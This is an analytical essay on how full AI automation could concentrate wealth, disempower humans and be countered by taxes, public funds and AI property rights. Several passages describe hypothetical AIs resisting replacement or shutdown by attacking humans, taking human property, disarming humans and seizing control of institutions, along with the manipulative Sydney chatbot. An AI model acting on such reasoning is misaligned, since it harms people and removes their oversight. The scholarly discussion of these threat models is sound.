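The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth concentrates over the generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. Until now, the return on capital has fallen when there was too much of it. A worker gets little from a third hammer, so as the rich accumulated hammers, each hammer earned less and the workers who used them earned more. Robots that need no workers would remove this limit on the concentration of wealth.

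Without wages, even small differences in saving and returns would compound. Suppose a rich family earns 10 percent on its wealth and reinvests nearly all of it, while a poorer family earns 8 percent and has to spend half of that return on living expenses. After a century, the ratio between their fortunes would be 400 times what it was at the start.

The rich are likely to earn more because they can pay for better advice and buy into private companies, which often grow fastest before the public can buy their shares. In the United States, private firms held 8 percent of corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent now. AI could narrow the gap by making it cheaper to pool small savings or to judge what a private company is worth, but Trammell and Patel doubt the gap would disappear.

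The gap matters for survival as well as for equality. If living costs rise 4 percent a year and a small investor earns 6 percent instead of 10, the fortune they need rises from $167,000 to $500,000, so people with the least wealth would need larger fortunes than those who earn higher returns.

In the past, founders of new companies grew richer than families with old fortunes, and people who lost their savings could go back to work. Under full automation, AIs would found the companies, and the gains would go to whoever owned the AIs. A family that spent or lost its capital would probably never recover. Trammell and Patel expect the Gini coefficient for income to reach perhaps 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

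They expect the world to end up in the hands of those who start out richest, save the most and take the right amount of risk. The Kelly rule, a formula that maximises the long-run growth of a fortune, gives that amount. For example, a yearly bet that pays back three times the stake or nothing, with equal chances, is good on average, but someone who stakes everything each year has less than one chance in a thousand of still having money after ten years. Someone following the Kelly rule would stake a quarter of their wealth each year.

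People who start with little can catch up with the rich only by risking more than the rule recommends, and they will probably go bust if they do. Someone who owns just enough to live on has good reason to risk less than the rule recommends, and so will probably survive but fall behind the rich.

### Does concentration matter?

Some economists doubt that capital would receive all the income. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, points out that investors stop adding machines once the returns are too low. They might want 3 percent a year for waiting and another 30 percent because hardware quickly becomes obsolete. Capital could then outgrow wages forever only if new machines kept earning at least 33 percent a year, however many already existed. Otherwise, capital's share of income might settle at 70 or 80 percent. Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically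 full automation*, also derive a condition that determines whether owners would receive all national income.

If Albrecht is right, people would keep a fifth or more of a much larger economy as wages, and far fewer would have to live on income from property. However, his argument does not cover the case in which machines can replace people perfectly, which is close to what full automation means. He agrees that labour's share would fall to zero in that case.

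Trammell is less certain than the original essay suggests. In a 2026 interview with Patel, he says full automation could raise or lower the share of income that goes to capital. It could fall if people soon had all the machine-made goods they wanted and spent most of their money on human performers and carers. He thinks this is unlikely. People have found new machine-made things to buy, though an economist in medieval Mongolia might have predicted that they would one day have enough horses, yurts and yogurt and would spend the rest of their money on singers.

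Zvi argues in *Dos Capital* that even if prices fall and quality rises, people with neither wages nor enough capital will starve. He is replying to an optimist who trusts in free markets, but the same point applies to *AI and the Human Condition*, by Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery. Thompson asks why anyone would care who owns the robots, since if AI can do everything, everyone can have everything, from food to any service they can imagine. This does not follow, because a robot that can bake bread for anyone still uses energy and grain, and its owner can sell the bread to whoever pays most.

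Thompson also expects people to find new kinds of work, as they did when farming fell from 81 percent of American jobs in 1810 to about 1 percent two centuries later. That would help only if customers kept preferring humans to machines that could also do the new jobs. Thompson thinks today's property laws would probably not survive such a change, and Zvi also doubts that they would.

Zvi agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their assumptions, but he finds some of those assumptions absurd. In particular, he asks why humans would remain the owners. If AIs are allowed to own property, the ones that invest best could end up with nearly all of it. Inequality among people bothers him much less. He would gladly let other people own galaxies if he had a thousand times his present wealth and did not age, as long as they did not use their wealth to gain power over him.

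In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander suggests that fortunes might not stay concentrated, because governments could redistribute wealth, settlers could divide up new planets, and rich families could have many heirs. If a rich person has four children and each of them has four, each grandchild inherits a sixteenth of the fortune. He doubts that inheritance would spread wealth much, since some of the rich would have few heirs and keep their fortunes together.

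He also expects wealth gaps between early and late savers. If investments grew a thousandfold in a year, someone who invested $25,000 would end the year with $25 million, while a friend who spent the same sum would have nothing. People born centuries later might never catch up with anyone who saved at the start.

Alexander thinks everyone else would be fine even if a few oligarchs owned nearly everything. In Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he jokes that the worst case is owning a moon in a galaxy that belongs to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who has pledged to give away 10 percent of his wealth. In his open thread, he calculates that after hundredfold growth, giving 1 percent of all wealth to people without savings would keep them as well off as they are now, and that after millionfold growth, 0.0001 percent would be enough.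 Americans already give about 2 percent of their income to charity.

These figures again assume that the cost of living does not rise with the economy. They also assume that people live on gifts instead of income from what they own. Unlike a shareholder, who can demand the next dividend, a person who lives on gifts has no right to the next gift.

### How newcomers could take the owners' share

When a rich family gains at a poor family's expense, humans still own the capital. Beren Millidge's essay *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* argues that humans as a whole would lose ground to AIs, even if nobody stole anything. Millidge expects this mainly because the most valuable capital of the future does not exist yet. Owning farmland in 1750 did not make anyone the owner of a railway in 1850, and owning today's companies might not bring a stake in whatever capital is most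 valuable after full automation.

Humans who buy a little of everything through an index fund could still miss much of the growth in an AI economy. Such a fund holds shares in every company on a list, but it covers existing public companies, and much of the growth in a technological revolution comes from new firms. Some of these need so little outside money that their founders keep most of the shares, and even a professional investor cannot buy into every start-up in Silicon Valley. If AIs founded their own companies and funded their growth from profits, human investors might never be offered shares.

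Owners also find it hard to charge each customer as much as that customer would pay. Suppose an owner offers to rent identical machines to three AI firms, which could make 10, 7 and 4 units from them. If the owner must charge everyone the same price, the best choice is 7. Two firms rent, the owner receives 14, and the first firm keeps 3 units. It can invest them and eventually buy its own machines. Owners could prevent this only by knowing exactly what each firm could earn, and in a fast-changing economy the firms would know this much better.

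Competition among AIs would close part of this leak. If many identical firms could all make 10 units from a machine, they would bid the rent up to 10 and keep nothing, just as the freely copied workers in the earlier island economy earn only their running costs. Firms could accumulate wealth only if they had something that others could not quickly copy, such as better information. The leak also requires AIs to own property, because if people own the AIs, whatever an AI firm keeps belongs to its human owners. Millidge accepts this and recommends preventing AIs from supporting and copying themselves independently. He thinks businesses have little reason to want AIs that can do so.

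Even small losses of ownership can add up over time. If newcomers take 1 percent of the human share in each round of investment, humans keep about 37 percent of their original share after 100 rounds (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

| Loss per round | Human share after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% |
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 0.1% | Practically nothing |

Millidge thinks that existing owners today probably capture less than half of the value that new investment creates. The last row exaggerates the effect of this, because it applies the loss to everything humans own. If owners instead keep what they have and newcomers take half of the growth on it, human wealth grows by 50 percent each time the economy doubles. After ten doublings, the economy is about 1,000 times as large, and humans own 6 percent of it but are 58 times as rich as they were at the start.

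They could live very well on that if their living costs had risen tenfold, but if costs had risen as much as the economy, they could afford only 6 percent of what they could at the start. In the earlier formula, the leak lowers *r*, and the danger is that *r* falls below *p*.

Owners may also have little control over what they own. Shareholders already know much less than managers about how a company works, and someone with a tiny stake in thousands of companies has little reason to find out. AI managers would think faster and could coordinate more easily. Humans might therefore lose practical control of the economy long before they lost legal ownership of it.

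Millidge still thinks people would probably live much better than today during the transition, which might last decades or centuries, even as their share of wealth and power shrank. People's long-term survival would depend on how hard AIs competed with each other and whether the AIs wanted the same resources as humans.

### What happened to the landed aristocracy

Millidge's main historical evidence is the decline of the European aristocracy after the Industrial Revolution began. Farmland in Britain did lose nearly all of its share of the nation's wealth. According to Piketty, it made up nearly two-thirds of Britain's capital in the early eighteenth century and was worth four to five years of national income. It now makes up less than 2 percent and is worth less than a tenth of a year's income. But the British economy has grown more than a hundredfold since 1700, so the farmland is probably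 worth more in real terms than it was then.

The aristocracy also declined later than one would expect if factory owners had simply overtaken it. The historian W. D. Rubinstein found that landowners still made up more than half of Britain's richest people until about 1880, a century after James Watt's steam engine. Cheap grain from America then helped lower English farm rents by about a quarter within twenty years. The top rate of inheritance tax rose from 8 percent in 1894 to 40 percent in 1919. Foreign competition and taxation thus caused much of the decline that Millidge attributes to new forms of capital.

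Some aristocrats did take the new opportunities. The Duke of Bridgewater built a canal in the 1760s to carry coal from his mines to Manchester, and the Grosvenor family is still among Britain's richest because London grew over its land. Many others could not easily have done the same, because family settlements stopped heirs from selling land until Parliament loosened the rules in 1882. Trammell and Patel expect wealthy families to use similar arrangements to protect their fortunes from reckless heirs. These arrangements can also stop a sensible heir from exchanging the family's capital for assets with better prospects.

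Individual families often kept more of their wealth than their class did. Gregory Clark and Neil Cummins followed rare surnames through English inheritance records from 1858 on and found that a family's wealth still predicted its descendants' wealth five generations later. But these families did not have to live on property alone. Their children could enter a profession or marry into industrial money, and the cheap grain that reduced landlords' rents also made their food cheaper. Owners in a fully automated economy would have no work to fall back on, and competition for land and energy could make food more expensive while the owners' share of the economy shrank.

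## Would human claims be honoured once humans produce nothing?

A share in a company supports its owner only while the company pays dividends and a court would make it pay. In a fully automated economy, AIs might run the company, the court and the police, and the owner would have no work to offer any of them. Humans could live off their capital only if their property rights stayed secure indefinitely among far more intelligent competitors. Hanson thinks ordinary law might be enough to protect those rights.

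### Choosing a country to retire in

Hanson (2009), in *Prefer Law to Values*, argues that humans could live comfortably on their savings in a strange and very rich world if AIs settle disputes with humans under the same law that they use among themselves. He compares the distant future to a foreign country where someone plans to retire. That person would look for low prices, people they liked and a low risk of robbery. They would not pick a country because its people were sickly, or study surveys of their moral opinions. Hanson thinks this was overlooked both by his students, who wanted robots to be weak, stupid and short-lived, and by experts at a workshop, who agreed that it was very important for robots to have the right goals.

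Hanson does not explain why AIs would use the same law for both. One of his readers replied that engineers who can make robots obey the law could also give them other goals, such as non-violence. That is true, but people who disagree about which goals robots should have might still agree on a law against theft.

### Giving AIs a stake in the law

The law currently treats AIs as property. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that this makes conflict likely. They consider AIs whose goals differ from people's and whose abilities are roughly human, so that they could resist being switched off but could not be sure of winning a fight. The company that owns such an AI wants to replace it with a more obedient one, and the AI wants to prevent this. Each side can attack, which means trying to disable the other permanently, or leave the other alone. Salib and Goldstein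 give the outcomes these values:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Only the ranking of the numbers matters. If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better either way, and the same is true for humans, so both attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

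A law against switching AIs off would not reliably solve the problem. Humans would have to give something up to follow it, so AIs would doubt that humans would keep it. The law also fails for some payoffs. Suppose a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. Humans would have to give up at least 1,000 of that to make obedience worthwhile for the AIs. That would leave humans with at most 2,999, less than the 3,000 they get by leaving the AIs alone.

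Salib and Goldstein propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue when they are harmed, as companies already can. A contract not to destroy humanity would be worthless, because nobody could enforce it after a breach. But a court could enforce an AI's agreement to design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, each side has earned 5,001 after 1,667 trades. That is more than a successful attack would have brought, so both sides have a reason to keep the peace.

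This leaves out how much the two sides care about the future. Salib and Goldstein write that including this would, in general, simply mean that more trades are needed, but sometimes no number is enough. If each trade is worth only a fraction *d* as much as the one before, because it comes later, an endless series of trades is worth

3 / (1 − d)

This exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. With a thousand trades a year, even an AI that discounts the future by 40 percent a year would meet this condition. But if human goods lost most of their usefulness, so that each trade was worth 0.003 to the AI instead of 3, an AI that discounts the future by just 1 percent a year would gain more by attacking.

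Peace also requires trust, because an AI that is certain humans will attack still does better to attack first. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to the AI, trading is the better choice only if the AI thinks the chance of a human attack is below one half. That limit rises to five in six if trade is worth 10,000.

There is some evidence that trade promotes peace. Salib and Goldstein cite a study of Indian cities, which found less religious violence today where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But in the Indian cities, each community had something the other wanted to buy.

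Salib and Goldstein concede that their proposal would stop protecting humans who had nothing to offer. Humans could sell land and other resources to AIs, but only once. Salib and Goldstein hope that comparative advantage will keep human work valuable for a long time, but people can keep a comparative advantage while their work earns almost nothing, as in the earlier example of the doctor. Under full automation, AIs would need some other reason to respect human property.

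### Could AIs rob only humans?

AIs might have reason to honour human claims because of their dealings with each other. Any group of AIs strong enough to rob humans could gain by doing so, but each member would then have to worry that a stronger group might rob it next. AIs that want to invest for centuries, and cannot know who will be strongest in the future, have reason to protect everyone's property. Assadi's suggestion that AIs would hesitate to damage capital markets rests on similar reasoning.

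A simple calculation shows when this fear would be enough. Suppose humans own a share *h* of all wealth, and the AIs take it and divide it in proportion to what each already owns. Every AI becomes 1/(1 − *h*) times as rich. If the precedent also adds *p* to the chance that an AI will later lose everything, the robbery multiplies its expected wealth by

(1 − p) / (1 − h)

AIs therefore gain from the robbery, on average, only if *p* is smaller than *h*. If humans own half of everything, AIs would gain even if the precedent added a 40 percent risk of ruin. If humans own a millionth, an added risk of one in 100,000 is enough to deter them. Humans would be a less tempting target if their share had shrunk without any theft. The temptation is greatest at the beginning, when humans still own almost everything, but that is also when AIs are least able to act on it.

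The size of *p* depends on whether robbing humans would endanger other owners. Pensioners are a useful comparison because they own a great deal, produce little and could not defend their savings by force. Workers could vote to confiscate those savings but don't, because they hope to retire themselves, care about their parents, and would find it hard to organise against millions of pensioners with votes and lawyers. AIs will never become human pensioners and may not care about them. If AIs are much better than people at coordinating, the difficulty of organising might not hold them back for long either.

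AIs might still have something like retirement, since a newer model could make an AI's work worthless and the AI would want to keep any property it owned. A rule that took property from everyone who produced nothing would threaten any AI that expected to become obsolete. But a rule that took property only from biological humans would threaten no AI, and there would be little doubt about who it applied to. Such a clear boundary could bring *p* close to zero, and even a tiny human share would then be worth taking. Uploads would blur the boundary, since they would run on the same hardware as AIs but have human memories and perhaps human relatives.

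The theft by legislation that Bostrom warns of could also take land from humans through a law that doesn't mention them. In the worked economy, the plot that feeds one person rents for 0.05 a year once the AIs have arrived. Suppose a new law taxes every such plot at 0.05 a year and spends the money on data centres. A company that works the plot with ten AIs produces 0.1, spends half on their upkeep and half on the tax, and breaks even. A person who eats everything the plot produces can't pay the tax and loses the land. Because the tax applies to everyone, no AI has to fear that it sets a precedent for theft.

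### Weak owners in history

Past governments have often taken one group's property while protecting everyone else's. Between 1536 and 1540, Henry VIII closed England's monasteries and took their land, with Parliament's approval. He and his successors sold much of it to nobles and gentry, whose own titles remained secure. The buyers were determined to keep it, and when Mary I restored Catholicism in the 1550s, she could not make them return it. Many of the monks received pensions for life, so they still had an income after losing their property.

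American law made a similar distinction in the nineteenth century. Courts enforced settlers' titles while the government took land from Native American nations, sometimes by war and sometimes by treaty or statute. Settlers did not conclude from this that their own farms were at risk. The Dawes Act of 1887 divided reservations into individual plots and opened much of the remaining land to settlers. By 1934, Native American holdings had fallen from about 138 million acres to about 48 million.

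In Portugal, by contrast, the damage spread to other owners. Salib and Goldstein quote a historian's account of the Inquisition, which pursued rich merchants of Jewish descent, took all their assets and used the money to find more victims. Foreigners became reluctant to do business with any Portuguese merchant, because they could not recover a loan once the Inquisition had imprisoned the borrower. The shared-law argument predicts this harm, but the harm did not protect the victims. The Inquisition gained from each confiscation while the whole country bore the cost, and according to the same account the king and nobles could do little to stop it.

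Japan's samurai show what can happen to people who live on payments for a service that others now perform more cheaply. They received hereditary stipends in return for military service, but in the 1870s the government replaced them with conscripts. It wanted to modernise quickly enough to resist the Western powers, and the stipends took up a large part of its revenue, so in 1876 it converted them into bonds that paid most samurai much less. Inflation soon reduced the bonds' value. Samurai who rebelled in 1877 lost to the conscript army.

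Some weak owners have kept what they had. Liechtenstein abolished its army in 1868 and has survived between stronger neighbours since, including through two world wars. Its neighbours would have gained only 160 square kilometres by annexing it, and doing so would have alarmed other small states. This fits the calculation above, in which a smaller share is safer.

In all these cases, the stronger side was human and the weaker side could still work or plead for sympathy. Many of the monks and samurai had to find other occupations. Humans in a fully automated economy would have no other work to turn to, so a settlement that cut their income would be far more dangerous.

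### Losing control without a theft

Humans could also keep legal title to everything they own and still lose the power to benefit from it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that markets, governments and culture now serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting, striking or boycotting, and partly because these institutions have never been able to function without people. AI could weaken both kinds of influence even if no AI plans to seize power.

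Household spending makes up about 70 percent of American GDP, and wages have made up about 60 percent for over a century. The American economy therefore consists largely of people making things for other people. As AIs become better at making decisions, a company that insists on human managers will lose business to companies that don't. The shift away from human workers could begin before machines can replace them, because students have little reason to spend years learning a skill that machines may soon have. Employers would then find fewer qualified people and have more reason to automate.

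Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible results. In the milder one, people become richer but have less and less say in what the economy does. In the more severe one, AIs outbid people for land and energy, and markets stop supplying some things that only humans need. Even people with money in the bank might then have nobody to maintain their water pipes, because there would be too few paying customers.

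Governments depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues draw the same lesson from oil states as *The Intelligence Curse*, and add that automated forces might carry out an order to fire on a crowd that even a dictator's human soldiers may refuse. If AIs also drafted and interpreted the laws, people might have to ask an AI to understand their own rights.

The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so beliefs that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear too. If AIs write, select and pass on most ideas, a belief could spread even if it only harmed people. Kulveit and colleagues give a mild early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody and manipulative personality called Sydney. Journalists and users wrote about it, and their texts became training data for later models.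 A few lines of prompting could then make even Llama 3.1, another company's model, behave like Sydney.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that using one of these institutions to correct another, for example by having the government tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, moves the problem elsewhere. People would rely on the government for food when it no longer needed their taxes. Companies that profit from AI could also use their money to influence the government, as tobacco companies did for decades. Because humans need considerable resources to live well, Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in extinction, and they know of no concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

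They also argue that making each AI follow its instructions would not be enough. This claim is easier to dispute than the rest. If AIs did what people asked, voters could have them explain new laws, expose lobbying and suggest improvements. The right to vote also doesn't depend on having a job, and pensioners are influential voters in many democracies. Evidence from oil states weakens the claim too, since oil income seems to do little political harm in countries that are already democratic.

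Kulveit and colleagues' best answer is that countries compete, so one that accepts slower growth to keep people in charge may fall behind one that does not, even if its AIs are obedient. *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* gives the precedent of countries where the aristocracy kept control, which tended to stay poor and lose out to those that industrialised. A country might avoid falling behind if its AIs could manage the economy as well as any rival's while people decided only what to do with the proceeds.

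*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for a different reason, which is that they all assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. This may be unrealistic, because mass unemployment or a revolt could disrupt the power stations, chip factories and customers that AI companies depend on. Such a crisis might let people change course while they still had some power, but it could also end with a government using AI to take control suddenly.

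Several people who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* have since organised workshops on whether any good and stable arrangement is possible after AGI. Millidge gave his talk on competition and kindness at one.

### Power that does not come from work

Trammell and Patel reject the assumption that people must be economically useful to have political power. Some scholars think democracy spread because industry brought together large numbers of workers who could organise and whose labour the rich needed. If so, democracy might not survive once that labour is worthless. Trammell and Patel reply that a group can also be powerful because it is able to destroy things, and that people could keep this power after their labour is no longer needed. They compare this to physical fitness. Office workers lost the exercise that farm work had given their ancestors, but they could get it at the gym without returning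 to the fields.

They mention a worker who threatens to release a virus unless the rich pay him $100,000 a year. This would be a crime today, but they argue that laws could change, and that a society could deliberately spread enough power to give everyone a say. They hope no one would have enough power to bring down the world. That balance would be hard to find, because a weapon that could deter a powerful state would also be very dangerous in the hands of one angry person.

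Humans need only a small share of a rich economy, so even a limited threat could secure that share. Suppose that AIs could support all humans for 1 unit a year, and that humans could destroy 10 units a year if this support stopped. Paying would then be cheaper than refusing. But if the AIs expect a return of 10 percent on their investments, paying 1 unit a year forever costs them as much as spending 10 units today. They would prefer to disarm humans if that cost less than 10 units, and the cost would probably fall as AIs became more capable.

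The threat also has to be one that humans would carry out and survive. A virus that kills people would not harm AIs, while an attack on the power grid would hurt both humans and AIs. Salib and Goldstein raise the possibility of a "dead hand", a system that would automatically destroy resources valuable to AIs if AIs took over. It resembles a Russian system that could reportedly launch nuclear weapons even if the country's leaders were dead. Such a system removes doubt about whether humans would carry out the threat, but a false alarm could cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

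Humans might do better to find strong allies. Bostrom suggested that advanced minds could prove they will never leave an alliance. He was discussing conscious agents in general, but the idea might also help biological humans. Humans cannot open their minds for inspection, and could not check an AI's mind without help. But AIs might be able to check each other, and a group of them could bind itself to protect all its members, including the humans. If a single commitment covered every member, no AI could betray the humans without also breaking its promise to the other AIs.

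Humans would have to join an alliance while they still controlled what AIs need, as with a deal for future sunlight. Their governments also decide whether AIs may own anything, so an AI that wants legal rights or a secure energy supply has a reason to accept a binding commitment in return. Once AIs get these things another way, an alliance would have little reason to admit them unless some of its members cared about humans. Even humans who joined in time would be safe only if their alliance was strong enough to defeat or deter its rivals.

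## What public arrangements could reserve part of the surplus for people?

Human governments still control taxes and the law on ownership, so they could reserve part of the surplus for people before AIs are able to object. But they now get much of their money from taxes on wages, and full automation would destroy that source. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that a government could raise from wages, as a share of total output:

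(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of output that goes to capital, and ε measures how strongly people cut their working hours when take-home pay falls. If ε is 0.5, taxes on wages can raise at most 46 percent of output when workers earn 60 percent of it, but only 9.5 percent when they earn 10 percent. All American taxes together raise about 25 percent of GDP, and taxes on wages could not raise that much at any tax rate once workers' share fell below 29 percent.

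### Taxing land and natural resources

A tax on rent takes part of the surplus without shrinking it. In the worked example, landlords receive 50 units a year. If the government took 40 of them, landlords would still lease their land to the highest bidder, 10,000 AIs would still work on it, and output would stay at 100. The 40 units would pay 800 people the 0.05 units each needs to live.

The revenue would also rise with the price of farmland. Suppose again that a person's food takes a thousandth of the land, and that the government collects all the rent and divides it equally among 1,000 people. Each person then receives exactly enough to rent one plot, however high AIs bid the rent. Equal payments would also protect people from the danger described earlier, that a land tax drives them off their plots.

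Competition between countries hardly erodes this tax, because nobody can move land abroad. But the tax can raise only what natural resources earn. As Trammell and Patel point out, nobody would want to own an acre that rents for $100 a year if the tax on it were $110. They put the earnings of natural resources at no more than 5 percent of world income, or about $750 per person.

Korinek and Lockwood suggest other fixed factors that could become valuable, such as radio frequencies, satellite orbits and datasets that nobody can recreate. They warn that some resources only look fixed. A heavy tax on rare earth deposits, for example, could stop companies from searching for new ones. Monopoly profits could also be taxed, because a company would keep producing even if it lost the part of its profit that exceeds what investors require. But a high profit may only be the reward for a risky investment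 that succeeded. If nine in ten AI start-ups fail, investors will fund them only if they can keep a large gain from the tenth.

### Taxing consumption

While machines are still scarce, most of the surplus will go to the owners of machines, not the owners of land. For that stage, Korinek and Lockwood recommend a tax on consumption, with equal payments to everyone.

This tax does not discourage saving. Suppose someone can spend $100 now or invest it until it becomes $200. A tax that doubles all prices halves what they can buy in either case, so waiting still doubles their consumption. A tax that took half of the investment profit would leave them with $150, so waiting would raise their consumption by only 50%.

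If the tax rate is τ and the government pays out all the revenue equally, a person's consumption is

(own spending power + τ × average spending power) / (1 + τ)

Two people who could spend 900 and 100 without the tax would consume 700 and 300 at a rate of 100 percent, and 540 and 460 at 900 percent. In theory, a high enough rate could make consumption almost equal without reducing investment. But at 900 percent, a $10 meal would cost $100, so people would try hard to buy meals off the books or cook for each other.

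The same reasoning applies to proposals to tax AI directly. Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI services that people buy for themselves, but not the computers or AI services that companies use in production, at least while people still consume most of what the economy produces. This advice suits AI companies, and they disclose that Korinek holds an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. Anthropic had no input into the analysis, which follows a standard result in tax theory.

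A consumption tax applies only to what people consume. An owner with $1 trillion who spends $100 million a year and reinvests the rest pays tax on a ten-thousandth of the fortune each year. Trammell and Patel therefore expect ownership to keep concentrating under such a tax, even if everyone receives a good income. If AIs came to own the capital and spent their income only on more chips, there might be almost no human consumption to tax.

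### Taxing capital

For that extreme case, Korinek and Lockwood compare AI-owned capital to a growing tree, and people have to decide how much of it to harvest each year. In their simplest model, the best tax rate on the capital is 1 − β, where β is how much people value consumption next year relative to consumption now. If β is 0.96, the rate is 4 percent.

Suppose 100 units of capital grow to 120 in a year. A 4 percent tax gives people 4.8 units and leaves 115.2 to grow, while a 10 percent tax gives them 12 and leaves 108. The higher rate pays people more for the first 15 years and less in every year after that. The best rate depends on how willing people are to wait, and it rises to about 11 percent if they care more about steady consumption over time. The model assumes that AIs who own everything would pay the tax.

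Trammell and Patel would start taxing capital much earlier, while people own it, and would tax large fortunes at higher rates. They want to keep ownership and power, as well as income, widely spread. They admit that these taxes would do more economic harm than they would today. Once machines can build more machines without human help, growth depends on how much owners reinvest, so a tax that discourages saving slows growth.

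Owners could also move their capital abroad faster. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one raises its tax. The investor leaves the existing machines where they are but puts all new investment into the other country. The low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after almost a decade at a return of 5 percent, but in less than a year at 100 percent. Robot factories also wouldn't need local workers, so owners could build them in an empty desert, on the open sea or in space.

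Governments can sometimes force a tax haven to cooperate. A 2010 American law threatened foreign banks with a 30 percent tax on payments from the United States if they hid American account holders, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. But a haven that attracted most of the world's robot factories might soon have a larger economy than all the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel see only a slim hope that AI will make a worldwide agreement easier to monitor and enforce.

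Albrecht objects that owners would save less even under a worldwide capital tax. If they insist on a 5 percent return after tax and the tax takes half, they will pay only for machines that earn at least 10 percent. Workers would then have fewer machines to work with and earn less. This is a strong objection to high capital taxes during the next few years, when most people still live on wages. It is weaker under full automation, when adding machines no longer raises wages, although slower growth would still leave less to share.

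Trammell and Patel think inheritance taxes would do less harm to saving, because about half of what people leave behind is money they had expected to live long enough to spend. They also consider requiring the rich to spend a minimum each year, as American law already requires of charitable foundations. Poorer owners might instead need a limit on their spending, since anyone who used up their capital could never earn it back.

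### Owning the companies

A government could also own part of the AI companies and pay out its share of the profits. Korinek and Lockwood see this as insurance. If AI disappoints, the shares earn little, but people still have their wages. If AI replaces workers, the shares should earn most just as wages and the taxes on them disappear.

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to create such a fund in the United States. According to The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI*, leading AI companies with annual revenue of at least $200 million would hand over half of their stock in a one-time tax. Sanders puts the fund's value at about $7 trillion and proposes to pay out 5 percent a year, or a little over $1,000 for each American. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the plan would also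 provide money for housing and other public needs.

The precedents are public funds financed by oil revenue. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders pushes for 50% public ownership of American AI companies* reports that Norway's fund is worth $2.3 trillion and that Alaska's has paid residents $1,000 to $2,000 a year. It also reports that OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit.

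The bill's chances are poor. IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026) describes a congressional report from August that warns of constitutional challenges. Taking half of a company's stock could also discourage future investment. An unexpected one-time tax doesn't discourage investments that have already been made, but after the government has done this once, investors may expect it to happen again and put their money elsewhere.

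The fund would also be far too small to replace wages. Paying every American $10,000 a year at the same payout rate would require a fund of about $70 trillion. The fund would grow with the companies it owned but, like an index fund, could fall behind the whole economy unless it also acquired shares in companies founded later.

### What would an income for everyone cost?

The Sanders fund would pay only Americans. If it divided the same money among everyone on Earth, each person would receive about $44 a year. A universal income that people could live on would cost far more, as these figures for eight billion people and a world output of roughly $120 trillion show:

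| Yearly income per person | Total cost | Share of present output | Growth at which it costs 5% of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,100 (extreme poverty line) | $9 trillion | 7% | 1.5-fold |
| $10,000 | $80 trillion | 67% | 13-fold |
| $40,000 | $320 trillion | 267% | 53-fold |

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, did the calculation for $40,000 with figures from 2017 and 2018 and found that output would have to grow 50- to 75-fold, or double about six times. Output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, so six doublings at that pace would take two centuries. If output grew 45 percent a year, as in Hanson's model, it would increase 53-fold in less than 11 years.

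These figures hold only if the cost of living stays the same. If output grew 53-fold, an income of $10,000 for everyone would cost about 1 percent of it. But if living costs also rose tenfold, each person would need $100,000 to live as they could on $10,000 before, and the total would be about 13 percent of output.

Bostrom and colleagues conclude that in a rich enough world, whether the powerful are generous at all matters more than how generous they are. They call this slight generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the Greek letter mathematicians use for a very small number. They imagine a state so rich that a thousandth of its output could give everyone in the world an excellent life. For that thousandth to pay everyone $40,000, the state's economy would have to be about 2,700 times the size of today's world economy, so a thousandth will not be enough for some time.

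The payments should also reach people in countries without an AI industry. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI bears her share of the risk that it destroys humanity, so she deserves a share of the benefits. An agreement to share should also be easier to reach before anyone knows which company or country will win, because all would gain from insurance against losing.

### Limits on copying

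No budget is large enough if recipients can copy themselves without limit. Suppose a government divides $320 trillion a year equally among eight billion people, giving each $40,000. It then admits one upload as a recipient, and the number of uploads doubles every week as they copy themselves. After 33 weeks, uploads outnumber humans and each recipient gets about $19,000 a year. Ten weeks later, each gets $36. Even if the budget doubled every month, payments would fall to $36 only about three months later than they otherwise would.

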